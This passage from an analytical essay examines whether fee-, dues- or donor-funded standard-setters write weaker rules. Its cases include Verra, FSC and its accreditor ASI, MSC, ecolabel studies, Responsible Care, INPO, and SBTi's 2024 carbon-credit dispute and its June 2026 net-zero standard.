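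More competition would not necessarily make fee-funded bodies stricter. Bolton and colleagues find that a monopolist can charge more for an inflated rating but probably also has more future profit to lose. *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) uses another model and finds that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings under competition than under monopoly. On that view, Verra's dominance of the carbon market is partly reassuring, because a body with 72% of all credits has a lot of future business to protect.

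Slow detection is a more serious problem for carbon credits than for debt. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, and call this a "somewhat extreme assumption". A carbon credit never defaults, and after the buyer retires it, nothing visible happens if the forest was never in danger. Outsiders can challenge the baseline, but the standard-setter can dispute their figures, as registries did in 2023. At Kariba, the Zimbabwean forest project, filings from 2011 contained the developer's lower forecast, but Carbon Pulse credits their discovery to an investigation published around the start of 2023 by SourceMaterial, a group of investigative journalists. By the time such a scandal breaks, the managers who approved the rules may have left.

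Standard-setters cannot be relied on to expose their own mistakes quickly. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) finds that rating agencies can be slow to acknowledge theirs. Whether mistakes are exposed therefore depends largely on whether outsiders can get the data and have the money to study it.

These models are a better guide to Verra's decisions about methodologies than to its project reviews, where it has little money at stake.

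### Non-profit status and reserves

Gbaguidi told Carbon Pulse that most people in the carbon market still thought non-profits were best placed to run registries, because of their legal status, their long record of advocacy and their expertise. In the United States, a non-profit must reinvest its surplus and cannot pay dividends. It also lacks the executive pay schemes common in commercial firms.

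These rules weaken both the motive for leniency and the fear of exposure. A director with no shares gains little personally from an extra $2m in levies and loses little from a scandal that costs the organisation $50m. Reducing both stakes by the same proportion does not change which is larger. The balance can change if the director would give up income to protect forests or the climate. Non-profit status probably attracts more such people, and it frees them from owners who want higher profits, but it cannot ensure that they prevail when a strict rule would mean dismissing colleagues.

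Reserves help with that difficulty. At the end of 2024 FSC had net assets of $55.8m, almost all in cash, equal to about nine months of that year's costs of $73.7m. If a demanding new rule cost FSC 40% of its annual fees, or about $28m a year, its reserves could cover the gap for roughly two years without any cuts, long enough to find out whether a stricter label attracts new clients. The $15.2m that FSC held at the end of 2018 would have covered the same loss for little more than six months.

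FSC built these reserves from surpluses, and most of its income comes from companies that want its label. Reserves therefore delay the effects of losing those companies without providing another source of income. They can also shrink relative to costs. FSC's net assets grew slightly in 2024, but its costs rose by a third, from $55.3m to $73.7m, so its reserves covered fewer months of costs than the nearly 12 they had covered a year earlier. An organisation that expands its staff and programmes in good years will find a fall in fees harder to bear, even if its reserves have grown.

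A reserve also makes it easier for FSC to survive a scandal. It gives FSC the means to be strict, but whether FSC uses it that way depends on its members and managers.

### Separating the roles

MSC relies on separation more than Verra does. It takes no money from fisheries or their auditors, and it leaves the auditors to review the evidence that fisheries submit. According to MSC's own analysis, most fisheries that try a preliminary assessment do not meet the standard at first and have to make significant improvements. So the standard keeps some fisheries out, at least for a time, but these results cannot show whether its requirements are strict enough.

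The separation is not complete, because some royalty money goes back to fisheries. MSC puts 5% of its royalties into a fund for research and improvements, and fisheries can apply to it for help staying certified. This makes certification more affordable for small fisheries and helps maintain the supply of fish on which MSC earns royalties.

Dividing the work among several organisations prevents any one of them from selling a certificate alone, but it gives none of them a reason to want fewer certificates. Elias Ayrey, chief scientist at the offset-rating company Renoster, made this complaint about the carbon market, where nobody in the process earns money by finding faults.

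### Assurance Services International

FSC's accreditor, ASI (founded in 2005), is a good test of role separation because FSC owns it. ASI supervises certification bodies and investigates fraud by certified companies (FSC, 2026). Its income rose from $7.6m in 2023 to $8.4m in 2024, about a tenth of the group's revenue. The $8.4m excludes any payments from FSC itself, because consolidated accounts leave out transactions within a group.

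ASI can be strict with a single certification body at little cost to the group. ASI might lose that customer, but the body's clients can transfer to a competitor and keep paying FSC's annual fee. ASI may even earn more from closer scrutiny, since it charges for some of its work by the hour. The conflict of interest is stronger when ASI finds a problem across a whole country or industry. Companies may then lose their certificates altogether and stop paying FSC's annual fees, which bring in more than eight times as much as ASI does.

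ASI's record includes some evidence of strictness in both situations. In December 2024 it suspended a certification body after finding evidence of "ghost audits". It has also investigated certification bodies across China and Türkiye, and its findings in Myanmar led FSC to impose further obligations on certification bodies that wanted to keep working there. An accreditor that existed only to protect fee income would have avoided such work. But this is FSC's own account of its subsidiary, and it includes no figures for the certificates or income FSC lost as a result.

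FSC also reports that major nonconformities (serious breaches by certification bodies) have generally declined over the past decade, and takes this as a sign of better auditing. Over the same period, ASI began concentrating its checks where it sees the most risk. Other things being equal, that change should have uncovered more breaches, so the decline supports FSC's interpretation. But the number would also fall if ASI carried out fewer checks or became more forgiving. Repeat audits of a random sample by someone outside the group would help settle the question.

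FSC influences ASI through contracts and yearly performance reviews as well as ownership. The reviews cover sensible matters, such as whether ASI completes its planned assessments and spots risks in time. They also cover how certification bodies perceive ASI, which could reveal incompetence or rudeness but gives the companies ASI supervises a say in its evaluation.

Some safeguards limit FSC's control over individual decisions. FSC also owns ASI's sister company, ASI North America, whose *Governance* page states that a committee of experts decides independently whether to accredit a client. ISEAL's *Assurance Services International* profile records an independent assessment of ASI against ISEAL's requirements for accreditors. ISEAL's assessments can catch poor procedures, but ISEAL is not a detached critic of certification. It is a membership association for sustainability standards, and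 Gold Standard cites its ISEAL membership as evidence of good governance.

FSC's members have worried more about weak supervision of ASI than about interference by FSC. In 2022 they voted for formal rules to govern ASI's relationship with FSC, but FSC did not start developing them until December 2025. In a motion that FSC (2025) published ahead of that year's General Assembly, members complained that FSC had "limited influence" over ASI's processes, and that some forest auditors might lack expertise in forestry or in environmental and social matters. Members from all three chambers backed the motion. A later French version, FSC's *Renforcement de l'expertise de la surveillance et de la responsabilité des auditeurs* (2025), added that certification bodies often relied on poorly trained subcontractors or affiliated offices, especially in countries that produce tropical timber. FSC's *Motions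 Outcomes* does not list the motion among those that members passed.

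## Whether bodies funded by their member companies write weaker rules

FSC gets almost none of its income from member dues. In an industry association, the companies that must follow the rules usually provide most of the funding and also choose the board. Such associations run ecolabels, safety programmes and codes of conduct. Researchers have compared the associations' rules with those of other standard-setters, and their members' conduct with that of non-members.

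### The arguments about dues

A company that dislikes a rule can leave the association and stop paying dues. The members that would have to change the most have the most reason to leave, so an association that wants to keep everyone will prefer rules that nearly everyone already meets. If members also vote on the rules, they can choose such rules without threatening to leave. Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2017), in *The institutional design of ecolabels*, add that consumers can rarely tell a weak label from a strong one. Members can therefore benefit from a label's reputation without paying for real improvements.

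However, an association funded by flat dues earns nothing extra by certifying more products. Suppose 40 companies each pay $250,000 a year. The association has $10m to spend whether its label appears on 100 products or 10,000. A rule that disqualifies half the products costs it nothing if every member stays, and $2m if eight members leave. This protection against leniency is weaker where large companies pay more, because one company that supplies a fifth of the budget can threaten the same loss alone.

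Members also know the technology. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how companies that meet to run a standard can exchange information about what works, which helps the worst performers most.

Members may even want strict rules for each other, because an accident at one company can damage them all. Whether they do depends on how much of the damage they share. In an industry of 50 companies, for example, following a safety rule might cost each company $5m a year and lower its own yearly chance of a serious accident by 0.2 percentage points.

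| Cost of an accident | What a company gains by complying alone | What it gains if all 50 comply | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn to every company in the industry | $2m | $100m | $5m |
| $1bn to the company responsible, $1m to each of the others | $2m | $2.1m | $5m |

In the second case, no company wants the rule. In the first, every company wants the others to follow it, and would vote for it if that were the only way to bind them. But each would still save $3m by quietly ignoring it. Companies that share a risk can therefore write a strict rule and then break it, unless somebody checks that they comply.

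### What 189 ecolabels require

Darnall, Ji and Potoski tested whether the type of organisation behind an ecolabel predicts the strength of its rules. They began with Ecolabel Index, a directory that held data on 436 labels in January 2013. They kept the 352 that had offices in OECD countries, were still operating in July 2014 and gave contact details online. The directory had complete information on 87 of these. The researchers surveyed the managers of the other 265 and received 102 replies, for a final sample of 189 labels.

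Managers answered yes-or-no questions about their rules, which the researchers coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The questions covered environmental performance, monitoring, and what happens when a product falls short. Industry associations sponsored 41 of the labels and governments 31. The other 117 had independent sponsors, meaning organisations with no industry affiliation, such as environmental groups and standard-setting bodies.

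| Rule | Industry | Independent | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must provide specific metrics or performance data | 93% | 79% | 90% |
| The sponsor assesses environmental or social impacts | 46% | 70% | 71% |
| Products must improve over time | 44% | 62% | 61% |
| A third party carries out audits | 49% | 64% | 68% |
| A third party certifies products | 54% | 68% | 55% |
| Companies issue corrective action reports | 68% | 80% | 65% |
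| Assessments or audit reports are public | 24% | 38% | 36% |

Darnall and colleagues conclude that industry labels have the weakest rules and independent labels the strongest, with governments in between. The gap between industry and independent labels is statistically significant at the 5% level for four rules: impact assessment, improvement over time, third-party audits and third-party certification. Industry labels did best on requiring data, but a company can report data every year without polluting less.

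The middle position of government labels is less certain. Independent labels did better than government ones on certification and corrective action, but those differences were significant only at the looser 10% level. Government labels did better than industry ones at the 5% level only on impact assessment. Five of the 21 comparisons between pairs of sponsors were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one, so the general pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

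A yes in this survey means only that a rule exists, however easy it is to meet. A label that only recommends corrective action reports counts the same as one that requires them. The labels' own managers gave the answers, and the comparison does not adjust for a label's size, age or type of product. Industry labels were also underrepresented, making up 22% of the sample but 30% of eligible labels. Darnall and colleagues suspect that managers of labels with weak rules preferred not to answer, which would make the true gap larger. This explanation is plausible, but they could not check it.

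The independent category causes the most difficulty for the question of funding, because FSC and MSC both fit its definition despite depending on fees and royalties. Darnall and colleagues acknowledge that financial dependence on industry could lead some independent sponsors to write weaker rules, but leave the question to later research. In LSE Business Review's *Which eco-labels deliver what they promise?* (2018), they suggest that standard-setting organisations have strong rules because they need credibility to survive. Fee-funded bodies make the same argument about their own reputations. The study therefore compares labels by whether industry governs them, and companies may be paying for labels in both groups.

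### What initial industry funding predicts

Van der Ven (2015), in *Correlates of rigorous and credible transnational governance*, examined funding directly, but only an ecolabel's initial funding. The study covers 123 organisations whose ecolabels were present in more than one country in 2013, the closest van der Ven could get to the full population. It counts an organisation as industry-funded if a corporation or industry association provided more than half of the initial funding for the organisation or its main standard.

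To compare labels for tourism with labels for timber, van der Ven scored each organisation on 38 recommendations drawn from ten guides to good practice. The recommendations include publishing standards, involving experts, giving disadvantaged groups a say, and having a system of sanctions. An organisation received 0, 1 or 2 points for each recommendation, and its score is the share of the available points it earned. The average was 0.54. FSC came first with 0.97 and MSC third with 0.92, so a standard-setter can depend on companies' money and still have careful procedures.

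The analysis then estimates how each characteristic relates to the score, holding the others constant. It uses the logarithm of y/(1 − y), where y is the score, so that predicted scores stay between 0 and 1. The table shows the results converted back into scores for an otherwise average organisation.

| Characteristic | Predicted score, starting from 0.54 | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
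| Industry provided most of the initial funding | 0.50 | No |
| Private, meaning that no state owns, governs or mainly funds it | 0.36 | Yes |
| Registered as a non-profit | 0.61 | Yes |
| An environmental group started it or provided most of the initial funding | 0.69 | Yes |
| Its label is on sale in 50 more countries | 0.67 | Yes |

Van der Ven finds no evidence that industry-funded organisations follow good practice less than others. But the estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from a score of about 0.40 to about 0.59, so the data are compatible with either no harmful effect of industry money or a large one.

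Industry-funded organisations also had two weaknesses that the overall score doesn't show. They scored about 12 percentage points lower on relevance, which includes involving experts in writing the standard, and about 10 points lower on rigour, which includes competent auditors and thorough checks. They did no worse on impartiality, transparency or consulting outsiders. Van der Ven warns that industry may have found a way to follow the more visible good practices and still produce standards that require little change.

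A later book, *Beyond Greenwash* (van der Ven, 2019), focuses less on a label's sponsors than on the companies it tries to certify. It argues that labels aimed at large companies and global markets follow better practices than labels with narrower ambitions because they attract more scrutiny from journalists and campaigners, involve more outsiders in their decisions to gain legitimacy, and earn enough from large clients to do the work properly. In fish farming, the book attributes the better practices of the Aquaculture Stewardship Council and Best Aquaculture Practices to their pursuit of large multinational retailers. Friend of the Sea and Naturland aimed at smaller companies in domestic markets and had worse practices.

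The third of those mechanisms supports the defenders of fee funding, since it treats money from large clients as a cause of good practice. But the causation could also run the other way, because good procedures may help a label win large retailers. The sponsor is also still relevant, despite the book's emphasis. In van der Ven's figures, backing from an environmental group is associated with about the same increase in score as 50 extra countries.

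### Why the comparisons disagree

A third comparison supports van der Ven. *Choose Your Own Adventure!* (2022), a chapter in a book on ecolabels and green buildings, examines more than 50 agricultural labels. It measures stringency by the number of standards a label requires and how critical they are, which reflects the content of the rules better than a yes-or-no survey. Labels with industry sponsors did not tend to be among the laxer ones, a result the chapter describes as surprising. Labels that involved a broader range of stakeholders put more emphasis on public benefits.

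The studies disagree partly because they sampled different labels. The survey by Darnall and colleagues could include a trade association's seal that appears in only one country, but van der Ven excluded such seals. If industry's weakest labels are small domestic ones, as *Beyond Greenwash* implies, a study of international labels would miss them. Farming may also differ from other sectors, because food companies have a lot to lose from a scandal. Van der Ven found higher scores among food and fisheries labels in most versions of the analysis.

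The studies also define industry sponsorship differently. Darnall and colleagues recorded who developed the label, and van der Ven recorded who provided most of the early money. In van der Ven's data, an organisation can count as both industry-funded and started by an environmental group, as the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil does, which lets the analysis separate the two influences. The simpler comparison by Darnall and colleagues cannot separate them. If environmental groups make labels stricter, their absence would leave industry labels weaker than others even if industry money had no effect.

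The two larger studies mostly agree where they measure similar things. Darnall and colleagues found that industry labels use third-party auditors less often, and van der Ven found that industry-funded organisations are weaker on auditing and checks. Neither found a significant difference in openness. The evidence that industry bodies check compliance less carefully is therefore better than the evidence that their rules are weaker in every respect.

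All three studies describe rules and procedures, and good procedures can accompany bad results. Carbon-offset labels had the third-highest sector average in van der Ven's data, at 0.66, yet developers in the same market obtained far too many credits under Verra's older forest methodologies. Van der Ven accepts that two organisations with equal scores could write very different standards. Researchers have to study what members of an industry programme do to find out whether they behave any better.

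### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry created the Responsible Care programme in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body with about 180 members, made participation in the programme a condition of membership.

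The programme consisted of ten principles and six codes, containing more than 100 management practices. According to King and Lenox, it specified what companies had to organise but set no targets for results. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste of no specified size, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, describe the same approach to chemical accidents, for which companies had to write plans and train staff but did not have to reach any particular level of safety.

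Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association did not require anyone else to verify the report. By the time of King and Lenox's study, it had not expelled any member for failing to comply, and a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason was competition law, which often limits how far companies may punish one another under a joint agreement.

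King and Lenox tested the programme against the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated each factory's expected emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured its performance by the difference between its actual and expected emissions.

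Members of Responsible Care were larger and better known than other chemical companies, as one would expect, since they had the most reputation to protect. They also polluted more than other companies of their size and sector, and after joining they improved more slowly than companies outside the programme. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period and improved faster after 1990 than before, but members improved no faster than they had previously. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have done more to improve non-members than members, perhaps by drawing public attention to the companies outside.

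The evidence that members did worse than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test has little power, because it relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier. The data cover only routine chemical releases, so they cannot show whether the programme prevented accidents or injuries.

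*Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already identified collective-action problems in the programme. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) draws partly on further studies of the programme's American version to discuss three obstacles that such schemes face. Bad performers may join for appearances, members may neglect commitments that nobody checks, and companies may leave the effort to others while sharing in the industry's better reputation.

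By 2002 the association had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, an industry spokesman told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King wrote that a federal report credited the research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. The results from 1987 to 1996 therefore describe a programme without outside checks and should not be held against the reformed version.

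### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The companies pay for INPO and their chief executives make up its board, so, like the Frontier Model Forum, it is governed by its funders. Its founders had considered a board of outsiders, but others argued that the industry would not accept such a board's authority. If relying on members' dues makes a standard-setter lenient, INPO should be weak.

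*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), the best-known study of INPO, draws on well over one hundred interviews and concludes that INPO was surprisingly strict. The title comes from a utility's chief executive, who told colleagues that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Electricity can come from other sources, so a second accident might have led the country to close every nuclear plant. The companies' situation was close to the first row of the table above, in which everyone wants the rule and somebody has to make sure each company follows it.

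INPO does this mainly by inspection. Its teams visit plants to examine equipment, staff training and knowledge, procedures and the quality of management. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, report that INPO carried out more than 1,200 of these peer reviews between 1980 and 2010, an average of over 16 at every plant. INPO presents the results in person to the company's chief executive, in front of the other managers.

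Once a year INPO also shows all the chief executives how it has graded each company, from one to five. Executives whose companies get the best grade receive praise and a plaque, while those at the bottom hear their companies' problems discussed frankly in front of their peers. One executive called this "management by embarrassment". Responsible Care relied on embarrassment too, but it had only the companies' own reports, whereas INPO has its own inspectors' findings.

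INPO went further when embarrassment failed at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. Its inspectors found that managers were unwilling to enforce proper standards, and a second inspection a year later found serious problems again. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and then met the company's leaders. The next inspection still found many problems. INPO finally set up an industry panel, which criticised the company's senior management so harshly that the board pushed the top managers into early retirement. Their successors carried out the reforms.

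Insurers gave companies another reason to cooperate. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, written soon after INPO opened with an annual budget of $11m, describes a plan under which companies would have to follow INPO's recommendations to qualify for insurance. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also points to the Price-Anderson Act, an American nuclear liability law that in effect makes the plants insure one another. An owner therefore has a financial stake in its competitors' safety and cannot easily escape a strict rule by leaving INPO.

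INPO cannot close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's safety regulator, can. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC inspected the plant itself and then ordered it to shut down. Following Rees, they call the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO seldom needs to call on the NRC as long as its members believe it might do so.

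INPO's independence still has limits. At first it circulated its inspection reports throughout the industry, and Rees found that they were strikingly tactful because chief executives were nervous about what they might say. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. Its chief executive, James Ellis, said this led to franker discussions. The change may well have made inspections more useful, but it made it harder for outsiders to judge whether INPO was strict.

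American nuclear plants became more reliable. They produced less than 50% of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. The risk of an unplanned shutdown fell faster after Three Mile Island than before, especially at the plants where it had been highest. The country had no further major nuclear accident in the period Taylor and Wolak studied.

They credit INPO with a major part in this, but also list other causes. The NRC changed its own supervision after the accident. Mergers reduced the number of operators from 45 in 1995 to 25, which put more plants under experienced ones. State regulators and electricity markets began to reward owners for keeping their plants running. Researchers also can't compare INPO's members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemicals, because INPO inspects every American plant. The case for INPO therefore rests on a detailed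 history of how it put pressure on companies, rather than on a statistical comparison like the one used against the early Responsible Care. The history is good evidence that a body run by its members can confront one of them, but it cannot show how much of the improvement INPO caused.

### What separates a strict club from a weak one

Members paid for both the chemical and the nuclear programmes, and industry executives sat on both boards, so dues cannot explain why one was stricter. But the two industries faced different kinds of shared danger. King and Lenox point out that chemical companies shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing what people think of the industry as well as by reducing pollution. Nuclear companies shared the risk of closure, which public relations could do little to prevent after another meltdown.

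A shared danger alone does not produce strict rules. In 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, had written many of the safety standards for offshore drilling. Industry officials told the presidential commission investigating the disaster that these standards had increasingly become a "lowest common denominator" that almost all operators could easily meet. The commission's account, quoted in Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report*, matches what critics of dues predict.

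The commission blamed a conflict between API's work writing safety standards and its lobbying for the industry's freedom from government oversight. API rejected the criticism in *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (2011), where an official accused the commission of casting doubt on a whole industry because of a single incident and said that companies had added safeguards both before and after it. The remark about the lowest common denominator comes from testimony, not a systematic comparison of standards, but it was made by people inside the industry who had little to gain from it.

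An association that lobbies has an extra reason to keep its rules easy, since it loses political influence as well as dues when a company leaves. INPO has avoided this conflict by working only on safety, despite calls for it to take up other nuclear industry issues. The chemical association began as a defence against harmful regulation and was still doing that work when it launched Responsible Care.

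How easily members can leave matters more than how they pay. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes that companies can enjoy many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without joining it. A chemical company could therefore leave an association with a demanding code and lose little. A nuclear company that left the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would risk losing its insurance and attract the regulator's attention, so threatening to withhold dues would give it little influence.

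The leaders of the Deepwater Horizon commission drew a similar lesson, telling the House Natural Resources Committee that the industry's self-policing should supplement government enforcement. The commission's staff considered an independent safety body for offshore drilling modelled on INPO, as Insurance Journal's *White House Panel* (2010) reported. King's list of what successful programmes have in common likewise includes pressure from regulators or campaign groups, and clear and impartial checks on whether members comply.

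The outside pressure can be unreliable. Some commentators quoted by Taylor and Wolak say the NRC leaves much of its oversight to INPO and often adopts INPO's standards as its own. If so, the NRC is a less independent check than it appears. The campaign group Public Citizen argues that the NRC's concern for production and profits delayed the shutdown and inspection of Davis-Besse, a troubled plant in Ohio.

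The members' interest in safety can also change. When regulators set the price of electricity, a nuclear company had little to gain by running a plant that ought to be shut. But many plants now sell into wholesale markets. Taylor and Wolak put the running cost of a nuclear plant at about $15 per megawatt-hour, and the price in Texas reached $3,000 in the summer of 2011. An owner who stops for a safety check when the price is that high gives up nearly all of that difference, while the other companies still share the cost if something goes wrong.

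## Whether donations free a standard-setter from pressure

A company that pays fees or dues can stop paying when a rule becomes too strict. A standard-setter that relies on donations is less exposed to that threat, because most of its money comes from outside the industry it sets rules for. Donors can also fund strict rules that clients would not pay for. In 2021 three philanthropic funds gave $37m to the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which writes rules for companies' climate targets. A 40% cut in claims would have cost Verra $9.2m a year, so the same sum would have covered that loss for four years.

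Donations leave SBTi with less to lose if a stricter standard drives companies away. According to SBTi's *How we are funded*, 72.8% of its income in 2024 was core funding, meaning foundation money it could spend as it liked. Another 24.6% came from fees for checking companies' targets, and 2.6% from grants for particular projects. If companies that pay 40% of the fees left because of a stricter standard, SBTi would lose about a tenth of its income, while FSC would lose more than a third.

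But SBTi depended heavily on two donors. The Bezos Earth Fund, which Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos created, and the IKEA Foundation supplied 61% of its funding in 2024, according to *Jeff Bezos' Earth Fund Cuts Off a Key Nonprofit*, a Guardian story republished by Mother Jones. If the two gave equal amounts, losing one would have cost SBTi about 30% of its income, a larger share than FSC would lose if any single certificate holder left.

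Donors also have opinions about the rules. A foundation that works on climate change usually has a view on how companies should tackle it, and may be running projects that depend on which approach the standard-setter chooses. It may want more participants, or it may move on to another cause.

Some donors are companies that the rules affect. SBTi's past funders include Amazon, the steelmaker ArcelorMittal, the cement maker Lafarge Holcim and the food company Danone. All but Amazon funded particular projects, in which SBTi writes guidance for a sector or updates a standard. A company that pays for such work may be helping to fund rules it will later have to follow, so calling the payment a donation does not remove the conflict of interest.

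### The carbon credit dispute at SBTi

SBTi, now a British charity, began as a collaboration between the disclosure organisation CDP, the United Nations Global Compact, the We Mean Business Coalition, the World Resources Institute and WWF. Companies submit targets for cutting their emissions, and a subsidiary checks them against SBTi's standards. The $37m in grants came from the Bezos Earth Fund, the IKEA Foundation and the Laudes Foundation. SBTi (2021) announced that the money would "accelerate the exponential growth" in the number of companies setting targets.

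For years SBTi did not let companies meet their targets by buying carbon credits. The rule mattered most for scope 3 emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and from customers using its products, and often make up most of its emissions. They are hard to cut because the company does not control the factories or vehicles involved.

On 9 April 2024 SBTi's trustees announced that they had decided to let companies use environmental attribute certificates, which include carbon credits, against scope 3 emissions "beyond the current limits". SBTi (2024) promised draft rules and limits by July and said it would leave judgements about the quality of credits to others.

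The announcement surprised most of the staff. Some thought someone had hacked the website, so they took the statement down, according to a Bloomberg report that Ostfeld cites. The next day, staff called for the chief executive's removal and for the trustees to reverse the plan, Jessop (2024) reported for Reuters. In a response published by the business news site Trellis, they apologised for the confusion and asked SBTi's partners to help hold those responsible to account.

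The trustees retreated in two steps. On 12 April they added a clarification that no standard had changed. Any change would need research, drafting and public consultation, then approval from SBTi's Technical Council, before the trustees could adopt it. A week later SBTi (2024) described the original statement as a "strategic steer" and regretted that it was open to misinterpretation. But the original had announced a decision, so the critics had not simply misread it.

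### What the Bezos Earth Fund may have done

The Bezos Earth Fund came under suspicion because it had its own interest in carbon credits. The fund and its partners had relaunched a carbon credit scheme at the UN climate summit in late 2023. According to the climate news site Grist, they planned to finish the scheme's framework by Earth Day 2024, less than two weeks after the trustees' statement. Ostfeld notes that the fund had also reportedly organised a private meeting before the statement.

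The fund told the Financial Times it had no involvement in the new policy. It said it wanted strict limits on any use of credits, so that they would strengthen companies' targets instead of undermining them.

Others wanted a similar change. The Nature Conservancy's *Environmental NGOs Call for Strengthened Carbon Credit Standards in Corporate Net-Zero Targets* describes a letter to SBTi in which six environmental groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund and the Wildlife Conservation Society, supported limited use of high-quality credits for scope 3 emissions. Companies with large scope 3 emissions and sellers of credits also had an interest in the change. Ostfeld cites an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that looser SBTi rules could help the carbon credit market grow to $1 trillion by 2050. The trustees could have reached their view without any pressure from a donor.

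The timing of the payments also weakens the simplest accusation, that the fund threatened to withhold money. The fund made its final payment in November 2023, according to ESG Post's *Bezos Earth Fund ends funding for Science Based Targets Initiative*. (SBTi may have counted part of the grant as income in 2024, which would explain the fund's share of that year's funding.) By April 2024 the fund had nothing left to withhold under the existing grant, though SBTi may have hoped for another. The public evidence shows that a major donor had a stake in the decision and reportedly had a chance to argue its case in private, but not that its money changed the trustees' minds.

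### The donor leaves

The end of the grant became public in February 2025. The Financial Times reported that the fund had stopped its support after staff complained about its influence, according to Energy Connects' *Bezos Earth Fund Cuts Ties With Climate Standards Group, FT Says* (2025). The fund and SBTi both said the $18m grant had always been due to end in 2024. The fund added that it had made no decision about future support because SBTi had not asked for more money.

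Doreen Stabinsky, a member of SBTi's Technical Council, told the Guardian that Bezos was "bowing down to Trump", who had just returned as US president. Peter Riggs of Pivot Point also suspected a political motive, but thought the fund might also have been unwilling to endorse so challenging a standard. Both were guessing, but SBTi's finances were vulnerable whatever the motive, because a three-year grant can end without anyone intending to punish the recipient.

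By March 2025 the IKEA Foundation was the only core donor on SBTi's list of current funders. Losing donors can make an organisation more dependent on income from its clients. If SBTi's core funding halved and its other income stayed the same, the share of its income from checking targets would rise from 24.6% to about 39%.

SBTi earns those fees through its wholly owned subsidiary, SBTi Services Limited. The charity writes the standards, and the subsidiary checks companies' targets against them. SBTi states that money from companies does not influence decisions about their targets. The conflict of interest is more direct than in FSC's ownership of ASI, because SBTi's subsidiary assesses companies itself and collects fees from them. The split can keep fee negotiations away from the people who write the rules, but the group still earns more when more companies apply.

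McGivern, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Climate Credibility*, reviewed SBTi and four other standard-setters and found that all five kept fundraising apart from technical work. They also found that SBTi has no separate body to check that it follows its own procedures when writing a standard. Its trustees, who issued the April 2024 statement, do the checking. The Global Reporting Initiative, which writes standards for sustainability reports, gives that job to people outside its main board.

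The IKEA Foundation, SBTi's main donor, paid for this review of SBTi's governance and offered guidance throughout. The review criticises some of SBTi's arrangements, but it is not a fully detached judgement on whether donors have too much influence. It also finds that funders are not always willing to pay for good governance. Donors who prefer to fund new projects can leave a standard-setter short of staff to manage conflicts of interest.

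### The standard of June 2026

SBTi published the revised standard in June 2026, after two public consultations, approval by the Technical Council and adoption by the trustees, according to SpecialChem's *SBTi publishes Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*. The standard does not allow companies to meet their targets by offsetting. They can get credit for supporting climate action beyond their own operations and suppliers, but must keep claims about that support separate from claims about cutting their own emissions.

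Some other parts of the standard became easier and others became harder. The comparison below draws on *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (Hans and Mooldijk, 2026), a review for the research organisation NewClimate Institute.

| Requirement | Version of April 2026 | Version of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offsetting to meet targets | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Long-term net-zero target | Mandatory | Optional |
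| Short-term scope 3 target | Mandatory if scope 3 exceeds 40% of emissions | Mandatory for large companies |
| Plan for changing the business | Not required | Required |
| Commitment to phase out revenue from fossil fuels | Not required | Required where relevant |
| Paying for carbon removal | Not required | At least 1% of emissions from 2035 |

Earlier drafts would also have required large electricity users to start matching their consumption with low-carbon power hour by hour, but the final version made this optional. It also lets a company that misses its targets remain compliant if it has made its best efforts and explains what went wrong, according to ESG Today's *SBTi Releases Finalized New Corporate Net Zero Standard*.

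Hans and Mooldijk worry that so much flexibility will turn SBTi into a campaign to sign up companies, when it should single out the best ones. They point out that under the old standard, the fast-fashion company Shein received the same validation as H&M, despite large differences in the quality of their climate plans. Companies can use either version of the standard until the end of 2027, so some will be able to choose the one that suits them better. WWF is more favourable and still calls SBTi the "gold standard" for corporate climate targets, but it is not a neutral judge because it helped found SBTi.

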